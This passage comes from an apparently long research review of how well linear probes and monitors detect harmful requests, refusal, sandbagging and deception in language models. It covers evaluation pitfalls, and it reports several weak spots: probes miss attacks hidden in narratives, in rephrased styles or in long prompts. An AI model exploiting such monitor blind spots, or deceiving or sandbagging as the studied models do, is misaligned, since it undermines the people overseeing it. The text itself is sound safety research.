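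The same-structure rewrites are the strongest evidence for this conclusion. "How to make a bread" is plainly harmless, so the probe must have flagged it for something other than harm. The paraphrases are harder to interpret because paraphrased text is less familiar, and the tests on new datasets showed that these probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as benign whether or not it is harmful. The probes might therefore have classified almost any paraphrase as benign. Checking whether they still flagged paraphrases of the harmful originals would have settled this.

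The activations may also contain a good measure of harmfulness that these probes did not use. Their training data included no harmless requests phrased like AdvBench's, so structure was enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on both harmless and harmful datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the probes' failure to the probing method, not to the models' understanding.

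### Shifted thresholds and lost rankings

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is just the share that scores above its cut-off. That share can drop sharply either because all scores shift down or because the probe no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the cut-off is 0, and harmful requests in the training data score about 3 and harmless ones about −3. If every score on a new dataset falls by 4, harmful requests score about −1 and harmless ones about −7. The probe misses every harmful request but still ranks them above the harmless ones, so a lower cut-off would fix the problem. If both groups instead score about −2, no cut-off can separate them.

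We can work out how much Wang and colleagues' figures reveal about the ranking. If a cut-off flags a share *t* of harmful texts and a share *f* of harmless ones, then the flagged harmful texts outrank the unflagged harmless ones, which accounts for *t*(1 − *f*) of all pairs. The unflagged harmful texts rank below the flagged harmless ones, which accounts for *f*(1 − *t*) of the pairs. Ignoring ties,

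*t*(1 − *f*) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − *f*(1 − *t*)

At its original cut-off, the Llama 3.1 70B probe flagged 0.4 per cent of AdvBench and 5.4 per cent of Dolly, so its AUROC on these two datasets could be anything from 0.004 to 0.946. For the 8B probe trained on BeaverTails, the range is 0.36 to 0.92. Either probe would have missed most attacks if deployed with its original cut-off, but both may still have been able to rank requests by harmfulness.

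*Prompted to Discriminate* avoids this ambiguity by comparing every malicious dataset with the same pool of benign prompts and reporting an AUROC. It leaves each dataset out of training in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was about 0.81 with an ordinary prompt and 0.91 when the prompt ended with an instruction to classify the input. These results don't conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, because the training data were more varied, but they show that the ranking can largely hold when the dataset changes.

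The suffix raised the average AUROC in Llama by 3.6 points when the classes were called "A" and "B", almost as much as the 3.8 points when they were called "malicious" and "benign". The benefit therefore came mostly from the classification format, so *Prompted to Discriminate* doesn't claim that its probes detect harmfulness itself.

If the harmless texts all come from one source, a probe can use features of that source to tell them from harmful texts. A probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails can succeed by learning what either dataset looks like, and in a test with a shared pool of harmless texts, a probe could score better by recognising the pool. Activations contain the information needed to do this. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1 per cent accuracy using one layer's raw activations, and 96.6 per cent using features from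 a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits activations into more interpretable components. The directions for dataset and for safety partly overlapped, but removing the dataset directions did not close the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Recognising the source therefore explains at most part of that gap.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking analyses of language models in a similar way, by repeating them on a network with random weights.

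The paper applies this check to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, another early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for grammatical categories beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it comes directly from the words. Even a random copy gives each word its own vector and passes traces of it through the layers, so a probe can learn which words go with which label.

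Harmfulness directions can also separate harmful from harmless prompts in an untrained model. Researchers tested this on 39 published training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They calculated difference-of-means directions for seven types of harm, using up to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts for each type and harmless prompts from Alpaca. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already about 0.9 at initialisation. A similar AUROC in the finished model is therefore not evidence that the model learned to represent harm during training.

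The researchers then had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. In some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so the rewording must have left other cues in place.

They also used the rewritten prompts from *False Sense of Security*. When the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, the AUROC was close to chance at initialisation and rose during training. When the harmless prompts were paraphrased, the AUROC was high again at early checkpoints. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that sentence structure is a strong cue. It also suggests that trained activations contain something useful beyond structure, because the finished model could rank prompts that the untrained one could not.

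A score that ranks new prompts better after training may still not measure harmfulness. The same-structure rewrites replace "bomb" with "bread", so the harmful and harmless prompts still differ in vocabulary. A random network gives "bomb" and "explosive" unrelated vectors, while a trained one gives them similar vectors. A direction for alarming subject matter would therefore also rank new prompts better as the model learned which words have related meanings.

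### Minimal pairs

Safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words provide a harder test. XSTest matches its 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, so that "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos tested each probe on an unseen type of prompt, such as figurative language, together with its unsafe counterpart. Learning to associate the word "person" with unsafe prompts in one group would therefore help a probe little with another group.

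Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than alarming vocabulary, and it shows that the false alarms Wang and colleagues found on XSTest are not inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish ordinary malicious and benign datasets, whereas Tsatsos's training data included safe prompts with alarming words.

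The advantage was less consistent on prompts from other sources. Tsatsos combined 1,319 safe prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, with 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The probes beat the text-only classifiers by only 0.03 to 0.20 in AUROC, depending on the model, and flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the safe prompts that sound harmful. Some of these false alarms could result from a cut-off that suited XSTest better, but AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so this can't explain the smaller advantage. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A later section describes probes that reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 on labels from an outside source, against 0.607 for a word-based classifier.

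### Production probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) shows what a probe needs to generalise beyond its training data. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and included harmless look-alikes in the training data, such as a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short examples. The researchers set thresholds on validation data that differed from both the training and the test data, so the test also covered shifts in the scores between datasets.

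The table compares two probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to judge the text. One is a linear probe that averages over all tokens. The other, which was selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages within short sliding windows and keeps the highest.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
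| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a narrative missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On very long prompts, the linear probe missed nearly all the attacks and flagged only 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts, which resembles the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Here the likely cause is that the probe averages its token scores, since each attack was a short request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. The selected probe caught 97 per cent of these attacks even though it had trained only on short prompts. A probe can therefore collapse on new data because of how it combines its token scores, even if it relies on the right information in each token.

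Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Changing the architecture helped far more than training the same probe many times from different random seeds and keeping the best. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took about 22 times as much compute.

The harmless look-alikes are the most relevant test of whether the probe relies on surface cues. The selected probe flagged 91.4 per cent of short attacks and 6.7 per cent of look-alikes, so by the inequality above, its AUROC for separating them is at least 0.85. Both groups concern hacking, so a probe that only detected the topic could not separate them this well. But the main comparison doesn't include a word-count classifier, and the probe had seen look-alikes in training, so we don't know how much of the result could be due to subtler differences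 in phrasing. The probe also missed over 40 per cent of the attacks that another model had hidden in a narrative, where the usual phrasing is absent.

### Deleting the telltale text

If researchers suspect that a score depends on a particular passage, they can delete the passage and test the score again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, filtering out text that reveals the behaviour, including system prompts and written reasoning. The filtering lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

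The sandbagging probe was no better than guessing once the text no longer revealed the behaviour. The specially trained models may also represent sandbagging differently from the models in the unfiltered tests, which could explain some of the drop. None of these probes measured the harmfulness of requests, for which the evidence is necessarily in the text. The closest equivalent test for a harmfulness probe is to replace explicit words while keeping the danger, as in the question about swapping a grandmother's pills.

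An audit of a probe for monitoring awareness, meaning a model's belief that someone is watching it, shows that deletion tests are useful but limited. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored contexts with an AUROC of 1.00. The two kinds of context differed by a tag in the system prompt, from which the model could infer whether its conversation would be used for training. When the auditor deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random passage of the same length hardly changed the AUROC, so the drop was due to the missing tag and not to the shorter prompt.

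The deletion test can't fully establish the auditor's conclusion that the probe tracked the prompt's text rather than the model's belief. The tag was the model's only evidence that anyone was watching, so a perfect measure of its belief would also have fallen to 0.50 when the tag was deleted. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could describe the monitoring in entirely different words. A score that measures belief should stay high. The auditor could also quote the tag in a document about some other system, where a score that measures belief should stay low but a tag detector would respond.

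The auditor also tested a refusal direction on harmful and harmless prompts that shared their trigger words. The direction separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on text statistics. The 0.97 is slightly inflated because the auditor chose the best of five layers using the same measure, but the top candidates scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Trigger words can't explain the separation, though the direction may have detected the coming refusal rather than the harm.

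## Whether different methods and types of harm agree

Each control in the previous section tests for a cue that the researcher already suspects. Comparing a score with a different measure of the same property can reveal unsuspected cues, provided the two methods don't share them. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix organises such comparisons. The researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and the matrix lists the correlation between every pair of measurements.

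### A worked matrix

Suppose a researcher measures harmfulness and refusal for the same set of requests. One method is to train a probe for each property. The other is an output judge, a second language model that reads each request with its answer and rates both properties. A simple model of each score is

*s* = *aT* + *bM* + noise

where *T* is the property and *M* is the effect of the method, such as a judge's habit of rating long texts higher on everything. All three of *s*, *T* and *M* have a variance of 1. Assume that the method effects are unrelated to each other and to the properties, and that harmfulness and refusal correlate at 0.3 in these requests. The expected correlations are then

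- *a*² for the same property measured by different methods
- 0.3*a*² + *b*² for different properties measured by the same method
- 0.3*a*² for different properties measured by different methods.

Repeating a measurement with the same method gives *a*² + *b*², its reliability, which goes on the diagonal. With the invented values *a*² = 0.70 and *b*² = 0.10, the matrix supports the construct:

| | Harmfulness, probe | Refusal, probe | Harmfulness, judge | Refusal, judge |
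|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, probe | 0.80 | | | |
| Refusal, probe | 0.31 | 0.80 | | |
| Harmfulness, judge | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.80 | |
| Refusal, judge | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The two harmfulness scores correlate at 0.70, although one comes from activations and the other from text. Campbell and Fiske require this figure to be clearly above zero, and also higher than the correlations between different properties, including those measured by the same method (0.31). With *a*² = 0.20 and *b*² = 0.70, also invented, the matrix reveals a method effect:

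| | Harmfulness, probe | Refusal, probe | Harmfulness, judge | Refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, probe | 0.90 | | | |
| Refusal, probe | 0.76 | 0.90 | | |
| Harmfulness, judge | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.90 | |
| Refusal, judge | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Here the harmfulness probe agrees much more closely with the refusal probe than with the judge's rating of harmfulness. The scores are more reliable than before (0.90 against 0.80), but most of their reliable variation comes from the method used.

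The requests have to include harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because harmfulness and refusal might correlate at 0.95 in ordinary safety data. Even the good scores for these two properties, with *a*² = 0.70, would then correlate at 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10, or about 0.77, when they come from the same method. That exceeds 0.70, so valid measures would fail Campbell and Fiske's test.

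### Probes trained on the same texts

The calculation assumed that the two methods' effects were unrelated. If they correlate at *κ*, the correlation between two measures of the same property becomes *a*² + *κb*². Suppose a researcher trains a logistic probe and a difference-of-means direction on the same 800 requests, and both pick up the same trigger words, so that *κ* is 0.9. With the values from the second matrix, the two scores correlate at 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.83, although harmfulness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in each score.

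A probe that works on a new subject may still be detecting the format of the examples if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a model's lies about one kind of fact and tested them on lies about other kinds. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.000. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the structure of the lies' shared template, and proposes testing them on lies in a different format.

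*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses the same requests in its datasets for general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and changes only the passage that determines the label. This controls well for wording within each dataset, but agreement between probes trained on the three datasets could partly come from the shared requests.

Truly different internal methods are harder to compare. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) planned to check linear probes against features from sparse autoencoders and against attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an output. It postponed the check against autoencoder features because each model has its own features, which makes comparison across model families difficult. An output judge avoids this problem, but it may respond to the same alarming words as the probe.

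### Fifty-five types of harm

Fraud, racial hatred and weapons may not have enough in common for one score to measure all of them. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each type of harm. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts of one type from ten harmless Alpaca instructions, apparently the same ten instructions for every probe. The probes used the output of the model's attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens.

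Every probe had a held-out accuracy above 0.84, with a mean of about 0.90 and a mean AUROC of about 0.97. Each probe had only 20 prompts, and a tenth of the data was held out for testing. A tenth of the prompts would be just two, so these figures must be calculated over individual tokens. If the researchers also split the data by token, tokens from one prompt could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier.

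Shah and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions span. They put the directions into a matrix and computed its singular values, *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on in decreasing order, which measure how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is the smallest *m* for which

(*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₘ²) / (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*₅₅²) ≥ *τ*

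With *τ* set to 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. In those layers, a single axis, the dominant direction, therefore accounts for at least 95 per cent of the total. If the 55 directions have equal lengths, their average squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees or less.

The shared baseline could produce this result even if harmfulness were not one property. Each direction points roughly from the Alpaca instructions to one type of harmful prompt. We can write it as *c* + *d*ₖ, where *c* is the difference from the Alpaca instructions that all the harmful prompts share and *d*ₖ is specific to type *k*. If *c* has a squared length of 20 and each *d*ₖ is perpendicular to it with a squared length of 1, then *c* accounts for 20/21 of the total squared length, or just over 95 per cent, and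 the effective rank is 1. This shared difference may consist partly of harmfulness, but it also includes any difference in format or style between the two prompt collections.

A researcher could separate these explanations by collecting prompts on 55 harmless subjects, such as cooking and astronomy, in the same format as the harmful prompts. They could then train probes to distinguish the prompts on each subject from the same Alpaca instructions. If the probes' directions also had an effective rank of 1, the low rank would be weak evidence about harm. A better test would compare each type of harm with its own harmless counterparts, such as questions about committing tax fraud with questions about filing a tax return.

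Other results in the paper suggest that the probes learned little about specific types of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader categories of harm, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072. In a separate collection of prompts, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Talal", "Halifax" and "the".

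Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes averaged about 0.87 in accuracy and about 0.96 in AUROC, so one direction per type doesn't contain all the information that separates the prompts. The new directions were also close to one another, with a single axis accounting for at least 84 per cent of their total in every layer. A dataset with several surface cues would give this result, as would a model that represents harm in several dimensions.

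### Tests of the dominant direction

To find out whether the dominant direction affects behaviour, Shah and colleagues removed it from the activations in five layers, and in a separate test removed all 55 directions. They gave the model 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the answers were safe. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, showed whether the model's general abilities had suffered. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2-7B:

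| Directions removed | Llama, safe answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, safe answers | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

The similar results for the two removals are weak evidence for a single dominant direction, although Shah and colleagues take them as support for one. A change of two answers in 100 is within the range of chance, and two interventions that do almost nothing will give similar results whether or not one direction dominates.

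Steering had a much larger effect. Subtracting the dominant direction while keeping each activation's length constant raised Llama's share of safe answers to 100 per cent at the best setting, with a small loss on MMLU. It also lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak generator, from 94 to 50 per cent.

This result may conflict with the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, who made models refuse more by adding a harmfulness direction. Whether it does depends on the sign of the dominant direction, which is arbitrary because a singular vector and its negative describe the same axis. If the direction pointed away from harm, subtracting it made requests seem more harmful, and the two results are consistent. If it pointed towards harm, the results conflict, and at least one of the directions represents something other than harmfulness.

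### Agreement between construction methods

Researchers can also build a direction for one property in several ways and compare the results. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this for a property unrelated to harm: whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that may have influenced its answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.

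Two of their vectors are differences of means. The contrastive vector compares the model's own responses that mention the hint with those that don't. The synthetic vector makes the same comparison between responses written from templates. The table shows how similar these two vectors are for the professor hint. It also shows how similar synthetic vectors for four different hints are to one another:

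| Model | Same hint, contrastive and synthetic | Different hints, both synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | −0.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the two smaller models, changing the method altered the direction far more than changing the hint did. This resembles the matrix with the method effect. The templates are a plausible cause because they can make all the synthetic vectors alike. But the two columns come from different layers, so depth may explain part of the gap.

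Nguyen and colleagues optimised two more vectors to make the model likely to produce chosen sentences about the hints. These were almost perpendicular to both differences of means in all three models (absolute cosines of at most 0.04). All four vectors still had similar effects on how often the models mentioned the hint, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction.

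The evidence for this conclusion is limited. In the 12B model, each of the four vectors raised the rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU questions. But the cosines come from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the contrastive vector for the same hint raised the rate by only 6 points (90 per cent interval ±9). The vectors for the smaller models agree mainly in that steering with them had almost no effect on most questions.

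The general point still holds for scores as well as for steering. As the section on refusal showed, even scores along perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated.

Two directions can also have a high cosine but produce scores that disagree. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.01 and 100, the scores correlate at −0.98. To check whether two harmfulness scores agree, researchers should therefore correlate them on the same texts, preferably texts that neither method used for training.

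Probes with similar accuracy on held-out labels can also differ when used for steering. Shah and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adjusts, instead of the attention output. These probes had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the attention probes. But steering with the dominant direction from the residual stream did not consistently improve safety, and the share of safe answers peaked at about 92 per cent.

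### Deception probes as a comparison

Research on deception has tested more thoroughly whether one score can cover several types of behaviour. Deception probes target the model's own conduct, whereas most harmfulness probes target a request, so the effect sizes may not carry over to harmfulness. Researchers can still use the same experimental designs, for example by training a probe on fraud and testing it on self-harm.

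Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple data, such as responses under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them in more realistic settings. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, extended the method by writing pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and bluffing, and training a probe on each pair in Gemma 2 9B. The same factual statements followed both instructions in a pair.

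Across ten deception datasets, the original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gain was 0.001 on a dataset where the model had to convince a user of something false, and 0.323 on one where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. The paper's published version, *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, reports a gain of 0.032 for a single probe used on every dataset. It concludes that developers should match probes to the types of deception they worry about.

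The larger average gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the winning probe using the test results, and one dataset had only 54 examples. The published version adds that experiments on synthetic data suggest the gain is achievable when the type of deception is known beforehand. Probes trained directly on nine of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993, but the probes may have relied on quirks of each dataset.

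Natarajan and colleagues also found that scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, which they interpret as evidence of a shared mechanism. But all the probes used the same model, layer and training facts, so these correlations don't show whether different methods agree. Seven control probes for non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking and protecting privacy, also correlated with one another, at 0.47 to 0.84. Joking and protecting privacy have little in common, so a good part of the agreement among the deception probes may come from the shared method.

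*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. In the largest model, the mean AUROC fell to 0.485 across eight styles that included pirate talk and sarcasm. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.983. The activations therefore contained information that generalized across styles but that the original probe had not used.

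The paper also rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction, partly because the first principal component (the axis along which the data vary most) gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more components recovered most of the signal. This argument is weak, since a linear probe on five components still projects activations onto one direction, just not the axis of greatest variation. The failure of probes to transfer between types of deception is better evidence. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, retraining at the best layer for the new type did not help in the 12B and 27B models, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the failure.

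A probe trained on one type of deception can even rank examples of another type in reverse. Another experiment trained probes on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging datasets in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 between datasets. Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones. The difference in format may explain this reversal, because the role-playing data are free dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses, so the smaller models were reading another model's deception rather than deceiving.

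A failed transfer doesn't prove that two types of behaviour have nothing in common. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compared probes trained on one source of deception data with probes trained on each target, restricting the latter to 100 principal components:

| Target | Trained on the source | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
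| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information needed for each target was available, but the source probe weighted other components too heavily. The researchers then had a language model inspect the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge which components would transfer. Using only the chosen components closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best possible selection on the insider-trading reports and 25 per cent on sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that the components a source probe relies on most encode surface features of its training data, while those that transfer encode the contrast more abstractly. A similar selection for harmfulness could show whether the types of harm share something that ordinary probes miss.

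### Agreement across model families

Many results for harmfulness come from a single model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 per cent on three safety benchmarks, all from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Directions from unrelated models have no common coordinates, so researchers can't compare their angles directly, but they can repeat the procedure in another model family and check whether the scores behave the same way.

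Tsatsos ran a more direct test on related models. He trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them unchanged to two further-trained versions of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The AUROC stayed similar, although the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests rotated by up to 35 degrees. This is good evidence that the probes still work after further training, but every comparison used a probe fitted to the same texts, so any reliance on surface cues in those texts would have carried over too.

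In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the Llama and Qwen probes performed similarly on held-out data similar to their training data, with mean accuracies of about 0.90 and 0.89. On HarmBench, however, the Qwen probes classified far more of the harmful prompts as safe, and every AutoDAN attack on Qwen succeeded both before and after steering. Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen probes relied more on cues specific to the training prompts, and the held-out accuracies don't show which explanation is correct.

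## Whether the score predicts what the model does

Most of the probes described so far predict how people labelled a request. A developer monitoring a deployed model usually needs to know whether the model will give a dangerous answer. If a probe gives a high score to a request for bomb instructions and the model refuses, the probe has labelled the request correctly, but there was no dangerous answer to prevent.

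Researchers make three claims about these scores. The weakest is that a score labels the input, as Latent Guard does. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a linear probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful prompts with an F1 of 86.9 per cent, better than much larger language models used as monitors. A stronger claim is that a score predicts whether the answer will be unsafe before the model writes it. The third is that a score adds information beyond a simpler measure, such as the length of the answer or a filter for stock refusal phrases. Success at labelling prompts is not evidence for either of the stronger claims.

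### Alarms when unsafe answers are rare

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 answers, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 189 alarms, or about 48 per cent, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

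where *π* is the share of answers that are unsafe, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Detecting every unsafe answer would raise the share of correct alarms only to 50 per cent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent.

A threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate on one set of answers may give a higher rate on another. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested probes and text monitors on complete answers from Qwen2.5-32B. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of the safe answers in a calibration set, then applied it to new answers. The last column below uses the resulting rates to calculate the share of correct alarms when 1 per cent of answers are unsafe:

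| Monitor | AUROC | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 19% |
| Probe with a rolling average | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Qwen3Guard, an existing text monitor | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 31% |

The AUROCs differ by at most 0.025, yet the share of alarms that are correct ranges from 12 to 82 per cent. A developer therefore needs the false-alarm rate on new data as well as the AUROC.

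### How the comparator changes the result

*Latent Safety Probes* gives the most detailed account of how a probe's apparent success depends on what it has to beat. Its basic measure is the predictive advantage,

PA = AUROC(probe) − AUROC(comparator)

with both scores tested on the same cases and labels. The original audit covered five scenarios, each with 12 combinations of model and random seed, for a total of 60. Ten of the 12 used chat models from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma families, and two used base models. The average advantage was +0.027, but the scenarios differed widely:

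| Scenario | Mean PA | Probe wins, ties, comparator wins | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request framed as a test or as real use | +0.385 | 12, 0, 0 | Very weak comparator |
| Jailbreak templates | +0.003 | 2, 9, 1 | Only one type of template |
| Changed persona | +0.204 | 11, 1, 0 | Answer length predicts the label |
| Pressure to agree with the user | −0.241 | 0, 0, 12 | Judges disagree about the labels |
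| Requests that mix languages | −0.217 | 0, 3, 9 | Probes are close to guessing |

In the first scenario, the comparator was a list of 16 refusal patterns. Its AUROC in the chat models was 0.312 to 0.487, worse than guessing. The largest advantage of a probe over the comparator was 0.611, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.923 and the comparator 0.312. A score that gave every case the same value would have had an AUROC of 0.5, an advantage of 0.188 over that comparator. Reversing the comparator's scores would have raised its AUROC to 0.688 and cut the probe's advantage to 0.235.

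Most of the probes' advantage disappeared when the researchers compared them with models trained as safety judges instead. They first gave each case the highest score from any of three judges. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.98 at labelling harmful requests, against 0.90 for the pooled judges, and 0.83 at predicting unsafe answers, against 0.84. One poor judge can spoil a ranking based on the highest score, so the researchers also compared the probes with the best single judge for each task. The probes' AUROC was then 0.018 higher for requests and 0.010 lower for answers. The researchers chose both the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the test results, so differences this small don't establish whether probes or judges are better.

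The judges also had an advantage when predicting the model's answers, because they had read those answers. A probe that did as well from the prompt alone would be useful, since it could flag a harmful answer before the model wrote anything. The labels also came from other judges, and a judge may share their mistakes.

A simple error can have a larger effect than any of these choices. In a separate comparison with a 72-billion-parameter judge, the researchers accidentally reversed the judge's scores, which gave the probe for Qwen3-8B an apparent advantage of 0.818. After they corrected the error, the advantage fell to 0.030.

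### Answer length and disputed labels

In the persona scenario, the label recorded whether a follow-up request succeeded. The researchers compared the probes with a classifier that used only the length of the model's response:

| Model | Probe | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

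Only the Mistral probe predicted the label better than response length did, and by just 0.025. A monitor can measure length only after the model has responded, so a probe that predicts less well could still be useful as an earlier warning. But if length predicts the label almost perfectly, as it does for Llama, the label may reflect little more than the difference between short refusals and full answers.

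The results on pressure to agree with the user are also hard to interpret because Llama Guard 3 agreed only weakly with two other judges, both large general-purpose models. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.24 and 0.28 between Llama Guard 3 and these two models, but 0.80 between the two models themselves. The comparator beat the probe in all 12 combinations, but without independent labels we can't tell whether it was better at detecting unsafe answers or only closer to one judge's standard.

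The failure on mixed-language requests resembles the collapse on new datasets described earlier. The researchers retrained the probes on ten languages, but the mean AUROC fell by 0.006 and stayed near 0.5. The failure therefore doesn't seem to come from languages missing from the training data.

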